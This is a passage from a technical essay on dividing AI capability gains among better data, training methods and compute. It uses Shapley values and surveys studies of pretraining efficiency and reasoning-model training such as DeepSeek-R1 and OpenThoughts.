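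The Shapley value, from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, averages a cause's credit over every order in which the causes could be added. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) uses it to divide an investment fund's returns among the decisions behind them. The paper sets four conditions that only the Shapley value meets: the baseline equals the result with every cause absent, the credits and the baseline add up to the actual result, causes with the same effect get the same credit, and a cause never loses credit when its contributions rise. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), a paper on explaining changes in a measured quantity, notes that the Shapley value also gives no credit to a cause that makes no difference in any combination.

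Moehle and colleagues simulated a fund with seven features and found the opposite pattern from the invented example. Adding features one at a time gave them too much credit, and removing them one at a time gave them too little, because the features overlapped. Reasoning models could show this pattern too. If a developer can teach a model to reason with either its own traces or a teacher's, removing one source alone might barely reduce performance, so ablating each in turn would suggest that neither mattered.

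*HyperSHAP* (2025) applies the same idea to hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training a machine learning model. An ordinary ablation switches from the old settings to the new ones one at a time, whereas the Shapley version tests every subset and so captures the interactions.

A human-designed method can also have a negative share of the progress when progress is measured only by benchmark scores. DeepSeek added a reward that kept R1's reasoning in one language, and its ablation showed that the reward slightly lowered performance. The company kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

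### What the average depends on

The Shapley value is a rule for sharing credit, and no experiment would show a loss of 17.5 points. It also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose the new method consists of an update rule and a training schedule, and neither has any effect without the other. If the analyst lists them separately, the update rule, the schedule and the self-generated data each get 13.3 points. The data's share falls from 44% to 33%, although every score is the same. Reasoning training involves many human ideas and only a few sources of data, so listing the ideas separately can lower the data's share.

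Shapley averages also need a score for every combination, and for RLVR some combinations may not exist. GRPO has nothing to compare if the only trace for a problem is a single human-written solution, so the score of 30 for the new method alone might be impossible to obtain. An analyst could use the baseline score of 20 instead, on the grounds that the method achieves nothing by itself. The method's credit then becomes (0 + 35) / 2 = 17.5 and the data's becomes (5 + 40) / 2 = 22.5, which swaps their shares because of one run that nobody can carry out. Moehle and colleagues mention a variant of the Shapley value that excludes impossible combinations, but it also changes how the credit is divided.

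### Compute as a third cause

Adding a third cause doubles the number of runs to eight and raises the number of possible orders in which the causes can be added from two to six. The first row of the table below repeats the invented scores, and the second gives scores for the same four recipes with ten times the compute.

| | Neither change | New method | Self-generated data | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
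| Old compute | 20 | 30 | 25 | 60 |
| Ten times the compute | 24 | 42 | 31 | 80 |

The gain is now 60 points. Self-generated data comes first in two of the six orders and last in two. In the remaining two it comes second, once after the new method and once after the extra compute. Its credit is therefore

(2/6 × 5) + (1/6 × 30) + (1/6 × 7) + (2/6 × 38) = 20.5 points.

The same sum gives the new method 28.5 points and compute 11. The data's share of the total falls from 44% to 34%.

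An analyst who overlooked the extra compute would compare the old runs with the best new one, using the scores 20, 30, 25 and 80. This would credit 27.5 points to self-generated data and 32.5 to the method. Those totals would include the 11 points that came from compute, 7 of them counted under self-generated data.

This mistake is easy to make, because writing traces takes compute. If a laboratory adds self-generated data and keeps its compute budget fixed, it has to use less compute on something else. If it lets the budget grow, the comparison mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the extra compute. Compute also can't be removed entirely, only returned to its old amount, so its share of the progress depends on the size of the increase the analyst chooses. For the same pair of recipes, ten times the compute and a hundred times the compute would give different answers.

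Each additional cause doubles the number of runs. The four candidates (self-generated data, human-designed methods, human-made data and compute) need 16 runs, and ten causes need 1,024. When there are too many combinations, Moehle and colleagues recommend randomly sampling some of the orders of adding causes. They can simulate a fund's past returns for each combination, but a developer has to train a model for each, so such tests are realistic only at small scale.

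### Score points and compute multiples

Each cause's share also depends on the unit used to measure progress. Compute-equivalent gains multiply rather than add like score points, so the analyst has to average their logarithms. On a standard S-curve, where each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a right answer, the original rise from 20 to 60 is equivalent to about a 43-fold increase in compute. The Shapley credits are about 8.5-fold for the method and 5-fold for the data, which multiply to roughly 43. Measured in logarithms, the data's share is 43%, almost the same as in points, because the curve is fairly straight between 20 and 60.

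Near the top of the scale, measuring gains in points gives different results from measuring them in equivalent compute. Suppose the baseline is 50, the data alone gives 75, the method alone gives 90, and both give 96. In points, the separate gains of 25 and 40 add up to more than the combined gain of 46, so the two causes appear to overlap. On the S-curve, the data has the same effect as 10 times the compute, the method 100 times, and both together 1,000 times. Since 1,000 is 10 times 100, the causes don't overlap by this measure.

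If the data is added after the method, it accounts for 6 of the 46 points gained, a little over an eighth, but for one of the three tenfold steps, which is a third. Because the score has a ceiling, whatever is added last looks small when measured in points.

Takeoff models usually measure progress in multiples of compute, so a share of the gain calculated from score points can be misleading if used in them directly. The analyst has to convert the original scores to compute multiples before dividing the gain among its causes.

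## Was earlier progress mostly better data or better algorithms?

Researchers have tested the split between data and methods most directly in pretraining, the stage before any reasoning training. There they can train small models with little compute, change either the text or the training method, and express the difference as a multiple of compute. One team attributes most of the gain to two changes in method, while another attributes most of it to better text. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how each team measured performance.

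### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and could use about 230 of them. They judged each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, on standard collections of text. Their starting point was a known pattern in which loss falls as models and training sets grow:

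L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens it trained on, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that the contribution of each weight and each token grows at a steady exponential rate over time. They attributed any improvement that the size of the model and its training set could not explain to the calendar year, and called this algorithmic progress.

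By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Later papers usually cite the 22,000-fold figure for the whole period from 2012. Compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, so it contributed somewhat more than the efficiency gains.

Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, and no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000. They also say their method cannot separate better text from better use of the same text, so the most cited number for "algorithmic" progress includes an unknown amount of progress from better data. The method also treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since written for Epoch AI that the economist Parker Whitfill's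 criticism of this assumption is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", because the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

### Many small changes and two large ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain by experiment. They trained very small models on a public collection of web pages and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) or the way the model represents word order. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

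Their baseline was the LSTM, a type of network common in language modelling before the Transformer. Switching to a modern Transformer with all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for changes they had not tested: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The combined gain was about 76-fold, which is 290 times too small.

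Gundlach and colleagues think scale explains most of the shortfall. They trained each type of model at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. In their fits, the reducible part of the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for the modern Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. As a result, the Transformer's advantage, measured as how many times more compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss, more than doubles with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The advantage was 7.9-fold at the loss their smaller models reached and 29-fold at the loss their larger ones reached. They extended the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), and estimated that at that scale even an early Transformer had a 352-fold advantage.

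The second large change was a new rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. The two rules give similar results at small scale but different results at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. They count it as an algorithmic improvement, although in practice the advice was to train on more text.

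Together, these two changes account for a gain of about 1,300 times. The other changes included add a factor of 2.6, which brings the total to 3,360, so the two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues list better data as one of several possible reasons for the gap.

The total is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the result fixed at a scale they had measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper put it at 6,930. The total's agreement with the older estimate to within a factor of 6.5 is therefore weak evidence that either figure is right. The experiments better support the more modest findings that most component changes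 bring small gains and that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

Other work also suggests that some innovations help mainly in large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes two studies of mixture-of-experts models that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grew with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the innovations that helped DeepSeek-V3 most also worked best at scale. DeepSeek trained that model in about 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on more powerful chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

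Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and only increases the compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, its advantage stays at twofold, so it shows no improvement. Nobody in this example invents anything after the first year, so a takeoff model that attributes the 63% to research would overstate the returns to research.

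### Crossing recipes with text

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments can't measure the contribution of better text. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and J. Han varied both the text and the recipe in an experiment they published in September 2026.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one published training recipe and one public text corpus. The recipes range from the one for GPT-2 to the one for OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, consists of pages that a trained classifier selected from a far larger web crawl as most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han trained models on all 49 combinations with the same compute budget. They also measured how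 performance changed with compute, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

They compared these models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because comparing their loss on one fixed text would favour models trained on similar text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and replacing the recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

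Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because a formula in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variance in the scores. But the gains overlap much more when measured as compute multiples. Better recipes alone gave 1.24-fold a year and better corpora alone gave 1.51-fold. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to 1.87-fold, but changing both together gave only 1.57-fold. Over six years, that compounds to a gain of about 15-fold, compared with 44-fold if the two were independent and 12-fold from better corpora alone.

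Both results can be true. Most of the variance among the 49 scores comes from large differences between corpora and recipes, so the formula can fit well overall and still miss an overlap between the gains from the newest recipe and the newest corpus. Points also don't convert into compute at a constant rate. A model with both improvements matches the old baseline at about a fifteenth of the compute, and newer recipes may help less at that smaller scale.

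The overlap affects how much credit the data gets. On a log scale, better text accounts for 92% of the joint gain if it is counted first and 52% if it is counted second, and the average (the Shapley value) is about 72%. Data accounts for more than half in every case, but "12.0 against 3.7" makes the comparison look more precise than it is.

Several features of the experiment favour data over algorithms. It starts in 2019, after the switch to the Transformer, so it leaves out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Its largest runs used about a millionth of the 10²⁵ FLOP that Ho and colleagues gave for frontier models in 2024. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a claim from one study that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows,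 until it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also argue that much research on models was valuable mainly because it kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that a test on small runs doesn't measure.

The results also depend on which datasets were chosen as representatives. The Pile, a corpus that mixes scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and code, did worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with simple questions in ordinary English. The ranking might have been different on a coding benchmark.

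### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed nearly the same experiment before Patel and Han ran it. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, he suggested training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each of those years, at fixed compute, and said he expected the datasets to matter more. He thinks forecasters mislead themselves when they call everything other than compute "algorithmic".

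Millidge bases his case mostly on experience and comparisons between models. Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet performs much better. He credits this almost entirely to datasets that are larger and much closer to the tasks people measure. He also cites the Phi models as evidence that better data can improve a model of fixed size. Finally, he notes that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each earn around $1 billion a year, as far as he can tell mostly from large AI developers.

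Part of this gain may be specific to the tests. Millidge himself compares newer models to children drilled for an exam, and guesses that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. If he is right, the same change in data could greatly improve results on a mathematics benchmark but have no effect, or even a negative one, on a broad sample of the web.

This also explains why the experiments on loss and the experiment on benchmarks seem to disagree. Ho and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed text. Choosing training data that resembles exam questions does little for that score, so most data progress was not part of the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain. Online, one reader cited Gundlach and colleagues in support of Millidge, then withdrew the claim after others pointed this out. One of Gundlach's co-authors said in the same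 discussion that the team does not claim that data fills the remaining gap, or that its results explain broader improvements in capability.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar view to Millidge's by another route. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and its correct scaling, amount to less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. He counts better data separately, along with methods for handling long inputs and engineering that gets more out of particular chips. He argues that gains from chip-specific engineering have a ceiling, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity. He puts RLVR in a fifth category, for changes that he doesn't think can really be measured as efficiency.

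Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Andrej Karpathy, who built it, says it costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes splits this 600-fold reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. He chose these factors to show that his account is plausible and didn't measure any of them. His data factor is in the same range as Patel and Han's 12, and his algorithm factor is close to their 3.7. The grid also starts from GPT-2 and OpenWebText, so this agreement is some reassurance about small models but very little about large ones.

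One reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues left more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models untested, including Muon, an optimizer that the reader credited with a roughly twofold gain. Byrnes first estimated the gain from core improvements at three- to fivefold, then raised it to tenfold after such comments. The co-author replied that the paper covers 2012 to 2023 by design. Another reader thought experiments on such tiny models could easily miss real gains. A commenter on Millidge's essay offered some support for this, comparing a gain of a little over threefold from modern components in the 3-million-weight models with a gain of over tenfold from roughly the same changes in a 124-million-weight model.

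Comparisons of finished models don't settle the question either. A reader noted that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matches two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a common-sense benchmark with roughly a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation or training data aimed at benchmarks, so the reader took this as evidence of a large algorithmic gain. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. He also acknowledged that DeepMind might have had better methods, and the published results fit both explanations.

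The most relevant objection for reasoning models came from a commenter who argued that synthetic data belongs under algorithms, because better algorithms produce it. The commenter added that the training problems used in RLVR would be useless if nobody had invented RLVR. This is the AlphaZero argument from the previous section, and it has the same weakness. But a narrower version applies even to filtered web text. UltraFineWeb is better than OpenWebText because people built and tested a better classifier, which is research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the related point about the grid that automated researchers could find improvements of this kind by trial and error, so progress that came from data could still speed up once AI does the research.

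### How fast is software progress?

Takeoff models need a yearly rate of progress as well as a split between data and methods. Software progress, meaning all improvement that doesn't come from more compute, includes both, so in principle its rate can be estimated without settling which improvements count as data and which as methods. The estimates still differ widely.

In his February 2026 essay, Anson Ho collects several estimates, including one by Whitfill and two co-authors and one by the researcher Aaron Scher. The table lists them alongside the experiments. Most of the ranges are confidence or credible intervals, but the one for Gundlach and colleagues converts the sensitivity test described above into a yearly rate.

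| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025, on easy benchmarks | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, by loss | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, by loss | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and co-authors | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 2–200× |
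| Anson Ho's own guess | All training, including reasoning | 10× | 2–50× |

Most of the higher estimates come from tracking how much less compute newer models need to reach the same score. These estimates can be far off when there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200-million-fold in a year.

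Anson Ho estimates progress at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and says he might give a different figure on another day. He doubts the estimate because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so 10× a year would imply a million-fold gain between two models whose architectures don't look very different. He concludes that better data and scale-dependent methods must both play a large part, though he isn't sure that even they can explain a gain that large. He leans towards data for the most recent period, because capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and methods that help only at larger scale can't easily explain that.

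Some of the apparent gain may come from uncounted compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. An analyst who counts only the small model's training sees an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. But training the small model required the teacher, so only a developer that already has a teacher saves that compute. If analysts leave out the teacher's compute, any reasoning model trained on another model's traces will look like rapid software progress.

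### What carries over to reasoning models

Neither experiment tested synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Patel and Han say that their corpora are mostly selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl. Their twelvefold data gain therefore measures how much people improved at collecting and filtering text, most of it presumably written by people. None of the gain comes from a model learning from its own output, so a finding that progress was mostly data would not support assuming a large self-generated-data loop in a takeoff model.

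In both pretraining experiments, the combined improvements gave less than expected from their separate gains, 7.9 rather than 21.7 in one and about 15 rather than 44 in the other. This overlap may not carry over to RLVR either, where the method and the model's own traces seem to give more together than separately.

The gains from reasoning training probably depend on scale. Forethought notes that, in several studies, small models trained with RLVR plateaued at a far lower level than larger models that had trained for longer. It considers this suggestive but inconclusive, partly because nobody has a clean way to measure how the gain changes with compute. Ho similarly thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2. Experiments on small models, the only ones outsiders can afford, may therefore understate how much the method helps at the frontier.

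Better pretraining data may also have contributed to reasoning models indirectly. Millidge calls RLVR one of the few true algorithmic breakthroughs of recent years, but says it was also substantially a data breakthrough, because reinforcement learning began to work only when pretrained models were good enough to earn some reward at the start. On that view, R1-Zero's improvement at competition mathematics was partly due to the text its base model was trained on, and an experiment that starts with a finished base model would not measure that contribution.

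## What do experiments show when only the data or only the algorithm is changed?

Patel and Han could pair any training recipe with any text because both already existed. In reasoning training, the model writes much of its own text as it learns, so researchers can't separate the two as easily. They usually change one and hold the other as steady as they can. Some keep the training method and change the traces, the questions or the filter. Others keep the model and the questions and change how the model learns from its attempts. Both kinds of change can affect scores a lot, and several of the largest effects depend on the data and the method together.

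### A model's own traces or a teacher's

DeepSeek compared self-generated data with teacher traces on one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems and learned from its own attempts. The other copy imitated about 800,000 samples from R1, with no reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in percent:

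| Benchmark | Own reinforcement learning | Imitating R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 25.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 17.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 2.7 |

Imitation also took less compute, not counting the compute used to train R1. R1's samples average about 5,400 tokens, so the whole set is about 4.3 billion tokens. If the other copy generated 512 traces per step, as R1-Zero did, it produced more than 5 million traces and still learned less.

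However, the two copies differed in their training methods and problem sets as well as in who wrote their traces, and more than a fifth of the imitation set was general material such as writing and factual questions. The 25.6-point gap on AIME therefore measures the combined effect of all these differences.

The result is also weak evidence of how useful self-generated data is at the frontier. R1 is a much larger model that became a good teacher partly by learning from its own traces, so the smaller model benefited indirectly from self-generated data. A developer with the strongest model has no better model to imitate, and DeepSeek expects that further progress will take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

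A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of which model generated the traces. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights, generate 256 responses to each of 7,500 training questions. They selected up to eight correct responses per question and fine-tuned the model on them, which amounts to a single round of STaR. They also trained a copy with reinforcement learning, collected correct responses from that copy, and separately fine-tuned the original model on those. They tested every version on 500 new problems.

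| Training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Base model imitates its own correct traces | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| Base model imitates the reinforcement-learned copy | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| Reinforcement-learned copy imitates itself | 84.4% | 74.4% |

Training the model to imitate its own traces mostly helped it with questions it had already seen. On new questions, it gained 0.8 points, compared with 12.2 from reinforcement learning. Both methods use self-generated data, so using such data can't by itself explain the larger gain.

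The base model gained 11.6 of those 12.2 points when it was trained to imitate traces from the copy trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning mattered here because it led the model to write better traces, and ordinary fine-tuning on those traces passed on nearly all the benefit. People who credit the gain to the algorithm and people who credit it to the data are therefore describing two steps of the same process.

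Some of the difference may arise because the base model had few or no correct responses to the hardest training questions, so its fine-tuning set contained fewer of those questions. Kim and colleagues also tried only one round of self-imitation, whereas STaR uses several. The copy trained with reinforcement learning wrote responses of about the same length, so longer thinking doesn't explain the result. A model with 3 billion weights showed the same pattern.

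### The stages of R1

DeepSeek's full-size model went through a similar sequence, though each stage changed several things at once. The table shows R1 at each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison. Codeforces is a programming contest site that rates competitors.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, after reinforcement learning alone | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% | 1444 |
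| R1, after fine-tuning on a few thousand readable traces | 59.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% | 1534 |
| R1, after its first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 1687 |
| R1, after fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 1746 |
| R1, after its second reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2029 |

The base model scored 15.6% on AIME. Training it to imitate a few thousand traces raised its score to 59.0%, achieving about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made with 5.3 million traces. But R1-Zero had generated those few thousand traces, and people and another model had then cleaned them up. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a model can learn quickly from good traces once reinforcement learning has been used to produce them.

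Imitating its own best traces helped R1 much less after reinforcement learning. Training on 800,000 samples at this stage added 4.1 points on AIME, just over one of its 30 problems, and about a point or less on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The smaller reinforcement-learned model in Kim and colleagues' table gained nothing at the corresponding step. R1 gained 19 points at this stage on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, which DeepSeek attributes to the software-engineering and general samples it mixed in.

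The last stage of R1's training raised its Codeforces rating by 283 points, although DeepSeek describes that stage's improvements in code and mathematics as marginal. The stage combined two kinds of reward with several kinds of problem, so it's unclear what caused the rise. The extra stages also didn't help on every test. R1-Zero, which had the least human input, still beats the finished R1 on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it scored 88.1% to R1's 78.8%.

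### Different questions, filters and teachers

If traces account for so much of the gain, it matters which questions they answer. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, tested such choices in more than 1,000 experiments for the OpenThoughts project. In each run, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, on 31,600 examples. R1 wrote the traces by default, and each score is an average over eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science.

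| Choice | Best option | Score | Weaker option | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | Code-golf puzzles from StackExchange | 38.8 | Weakest of 27 sources | 21.6 |
| Source of mathematics questions | OpenMath-2-Math | 38.1 | Weakest of 21 sources | 24.4 |
| Source of science questions | Physics questions from StackExchange | 34.3 | Weakest of 14 sources | 21.9 |
| Number of code sources mixed | Two | 41.3 | Sixteen | 36.4 |
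| Filter for mathematics questions | Length of GPT-4.1-mini's responses | 41.9 | A simple text classifier | 35.6 |
| Traces per science question | Sixteen | 36.2 | One | 34.2 |

Before this training, the model averaged about 31 on the same eight benchmarks. Training on the weakest sources therefore lowered its average, even though R1, a strong teacher, wrote every trace.

Whether a person or a language model wrote the questions made little difference. Training on questions generated by a language model gave a score of 58.8 on mathematics benchmarks, and training on human-written questions from a collection called NuminaMath gave 58.5, a difference well within the margin of error. People contributed mostly by finding out which sources and filters worked. Guha and colleagues kept the best option at each step before testing the next choice, so the credit each step gets depends on the order of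 the steps, as in the phi-1 experiments.

They also found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than R1, although it scores lower on the benchmarks. This complicates the idea of a data loop in which each better model writes better training data. Kim and colleagues' small model did write far better traces after it improved, but among models that already reason well, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more useful traces. QwQ may suit the student better because both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and QwQ is closer to the student in size than R1 is.

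Guha and colleagues found that checking the teacher's answers made no significant difference, whichever checking method they used. But STaR and R1-Zero could not work without a verifier. One likely reason is that a strong teacher is right often enough that its errors do little harm, while a model learning from its own attempts needs a verifier to identify which ones to repeat. If so, a verifier contributes more when a model learns from its own traces, and an experiment with a teacher would understate that contribution.

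The 17-point spread between code sources in Guha and colleagues' experiments shows that training data can matter a great deal. But they fine-tuned the same way in all these comparisons, so their results can't show that data matters more than algorithms. Li and colleagues nonetheless cite this work among studies suggesting that data often affects performance more than algorithms do.

### Traces without new questions

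A dataset of teacher traces includes questions, reasoning and answers. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests which part improves the trained model. The researchers had the reasoning model Qwen3-32B solve 20,480 mathematics questions and kept only the solutions with correct answers. For a second dataset, they deleted the long reasoning and left the short worked solution that follows it. They also tried solutions from NuminaMath, which they treat as lower in quality, and long traces about Countdown, a game of combining a few given numbers to reach a target. They trained three base models on each dataset with the same schedule. The table gives the models' scores on AIME 2024.

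| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 12.0% | 1.7% |
| Mathematics questions with long traces | 66.0% | 47.7% | 16.7% |
| Same questions with short solutions | 17.0% | 13.3% | 5.0% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Countdown with long traces | 41.7% | 26.0% | 2.3% |

Training the 14-billion-weight model on questions with long traces raised its score by 51 points, while the same questions with short solutions raised it by only 2. The long traces therefore account for 49 points. Some of those must come from the model thinking longer during the test, which this experiment can't separate from the effect of the training.

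Training on the Countdown traces, which contain no competition problems, raised the same model's score on competition mathematics by 27 points, more than half the full gain. Ren and colleagues suggest that habits such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end carry over from the game. So much of what a teacher passes on may be a way of working that applies to many subjects.

The data's apparent value depended on how many times the model trained on it. After one pass through the mathematics traces, the 14-billion-weight model improved at mathematics but hardly at all on some other tests, and it got worse at following instructions. With more passes, performance on those other tests dipped, recovered, and in most cases ended above the base model. Stopping early would have suggested that long traces teach a model nothing beyond mathematics. Using R1 instead of Qwen3-32B as the teacher,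 on the same questions, made only a modest difference.

### A thousand examples or a million

If reasoning traces mostly teach a way of working, a model may not need many of them. s1 and LIMO, two datasets from 2025, contain about a thousand examples each. Their developers picked hard, high-quality problems by hand and reported results competitive with those from much larger datasets. Kim and colleagues list s1 among datasets that use a reasoning model's responses, and LIMO among those whose answers people constructed. *Prompting Test-Time Scaling Is A Strong LLM Reasoning Data Augmentation* (2025) starts from only 90 problems. It wraps each one in several differently worded instructions, collects a model's response to each version, and reports that fine-tuning on these responses rivals fine-tuning on the thousand-example datasets.

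Larger datasets still help if their quality holds up. Guha and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-weight model on s1.1 (an updated s1), on LIMO and on their own data in a range of sizes. Their own data gave better results than the other two sets, and the model kept improving as they added more. Li and colleagues explain the success of small sets by proposing that a few demonstrations can bring out a skill only if the base model already has it in some form.

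The count of examples also hides how often the model sees each one. Li and colleagues describe a rule from Tan and colleagues (2026) that separates the two:

D_total = D_unique × τ

Here D_unique is the number of different examples and τ is the number of times training uses each. Ren and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on 2,500 examples eight times each and another on 20,000 examples once each. Both copies had a D_total of about 20,000 and received 640 updates, but the first scored 61.7% on AIME and the second scored 48.0%. A third copy, trained on all 20,000 examples eight times each in larger batches, scored 66.0%, which was 4.3 points higher than the first copy but took eight times the compute.

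A model that imitates a teacher trains on the same trace on each pass through the data. In RLVR, the model generates new traces each time it repeats a question, and it has improved slightly since the last pass. Self-generated data can therefore grow while the set of questions and answer keys stays fixed.

### The base model

How much a dataset helps depends on the model trained on it. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the same long traces raised AIME scores by 51 points for Qwen3-14B, 36 for Qwen3-8B and 15 for InternLM2.5-20B, the largest of the three. Some weaker models copied only the length of the teacher's reasoning and gained little or nothing in accuracy.

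DeepSeek found the same dependence when it held the algorithm fixed. Early in its project, it tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-weight model and a 16-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their responses became repetitive as they grew longer. The same approach worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights. Size wasn't the only factor, because a 7-billion-weight model that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version.

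These failures fit Millidge's point that reinforcement learning began to work only once pretrained models were good enough. The gain an experiment measures from reinforcement learning could therefore range from nothing on a weak model to 60 points on a strong one.

### Same model, same questions, different algorithm

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study the algorithm side. In their main experiments, a model with 8 billion weights practised on about 52,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per update. The researchers held back another 1,000 problems from the same collection and measured the model's pass rate on them throughout training. With the model and the problems fixed, the pass rate followed a curve:

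R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

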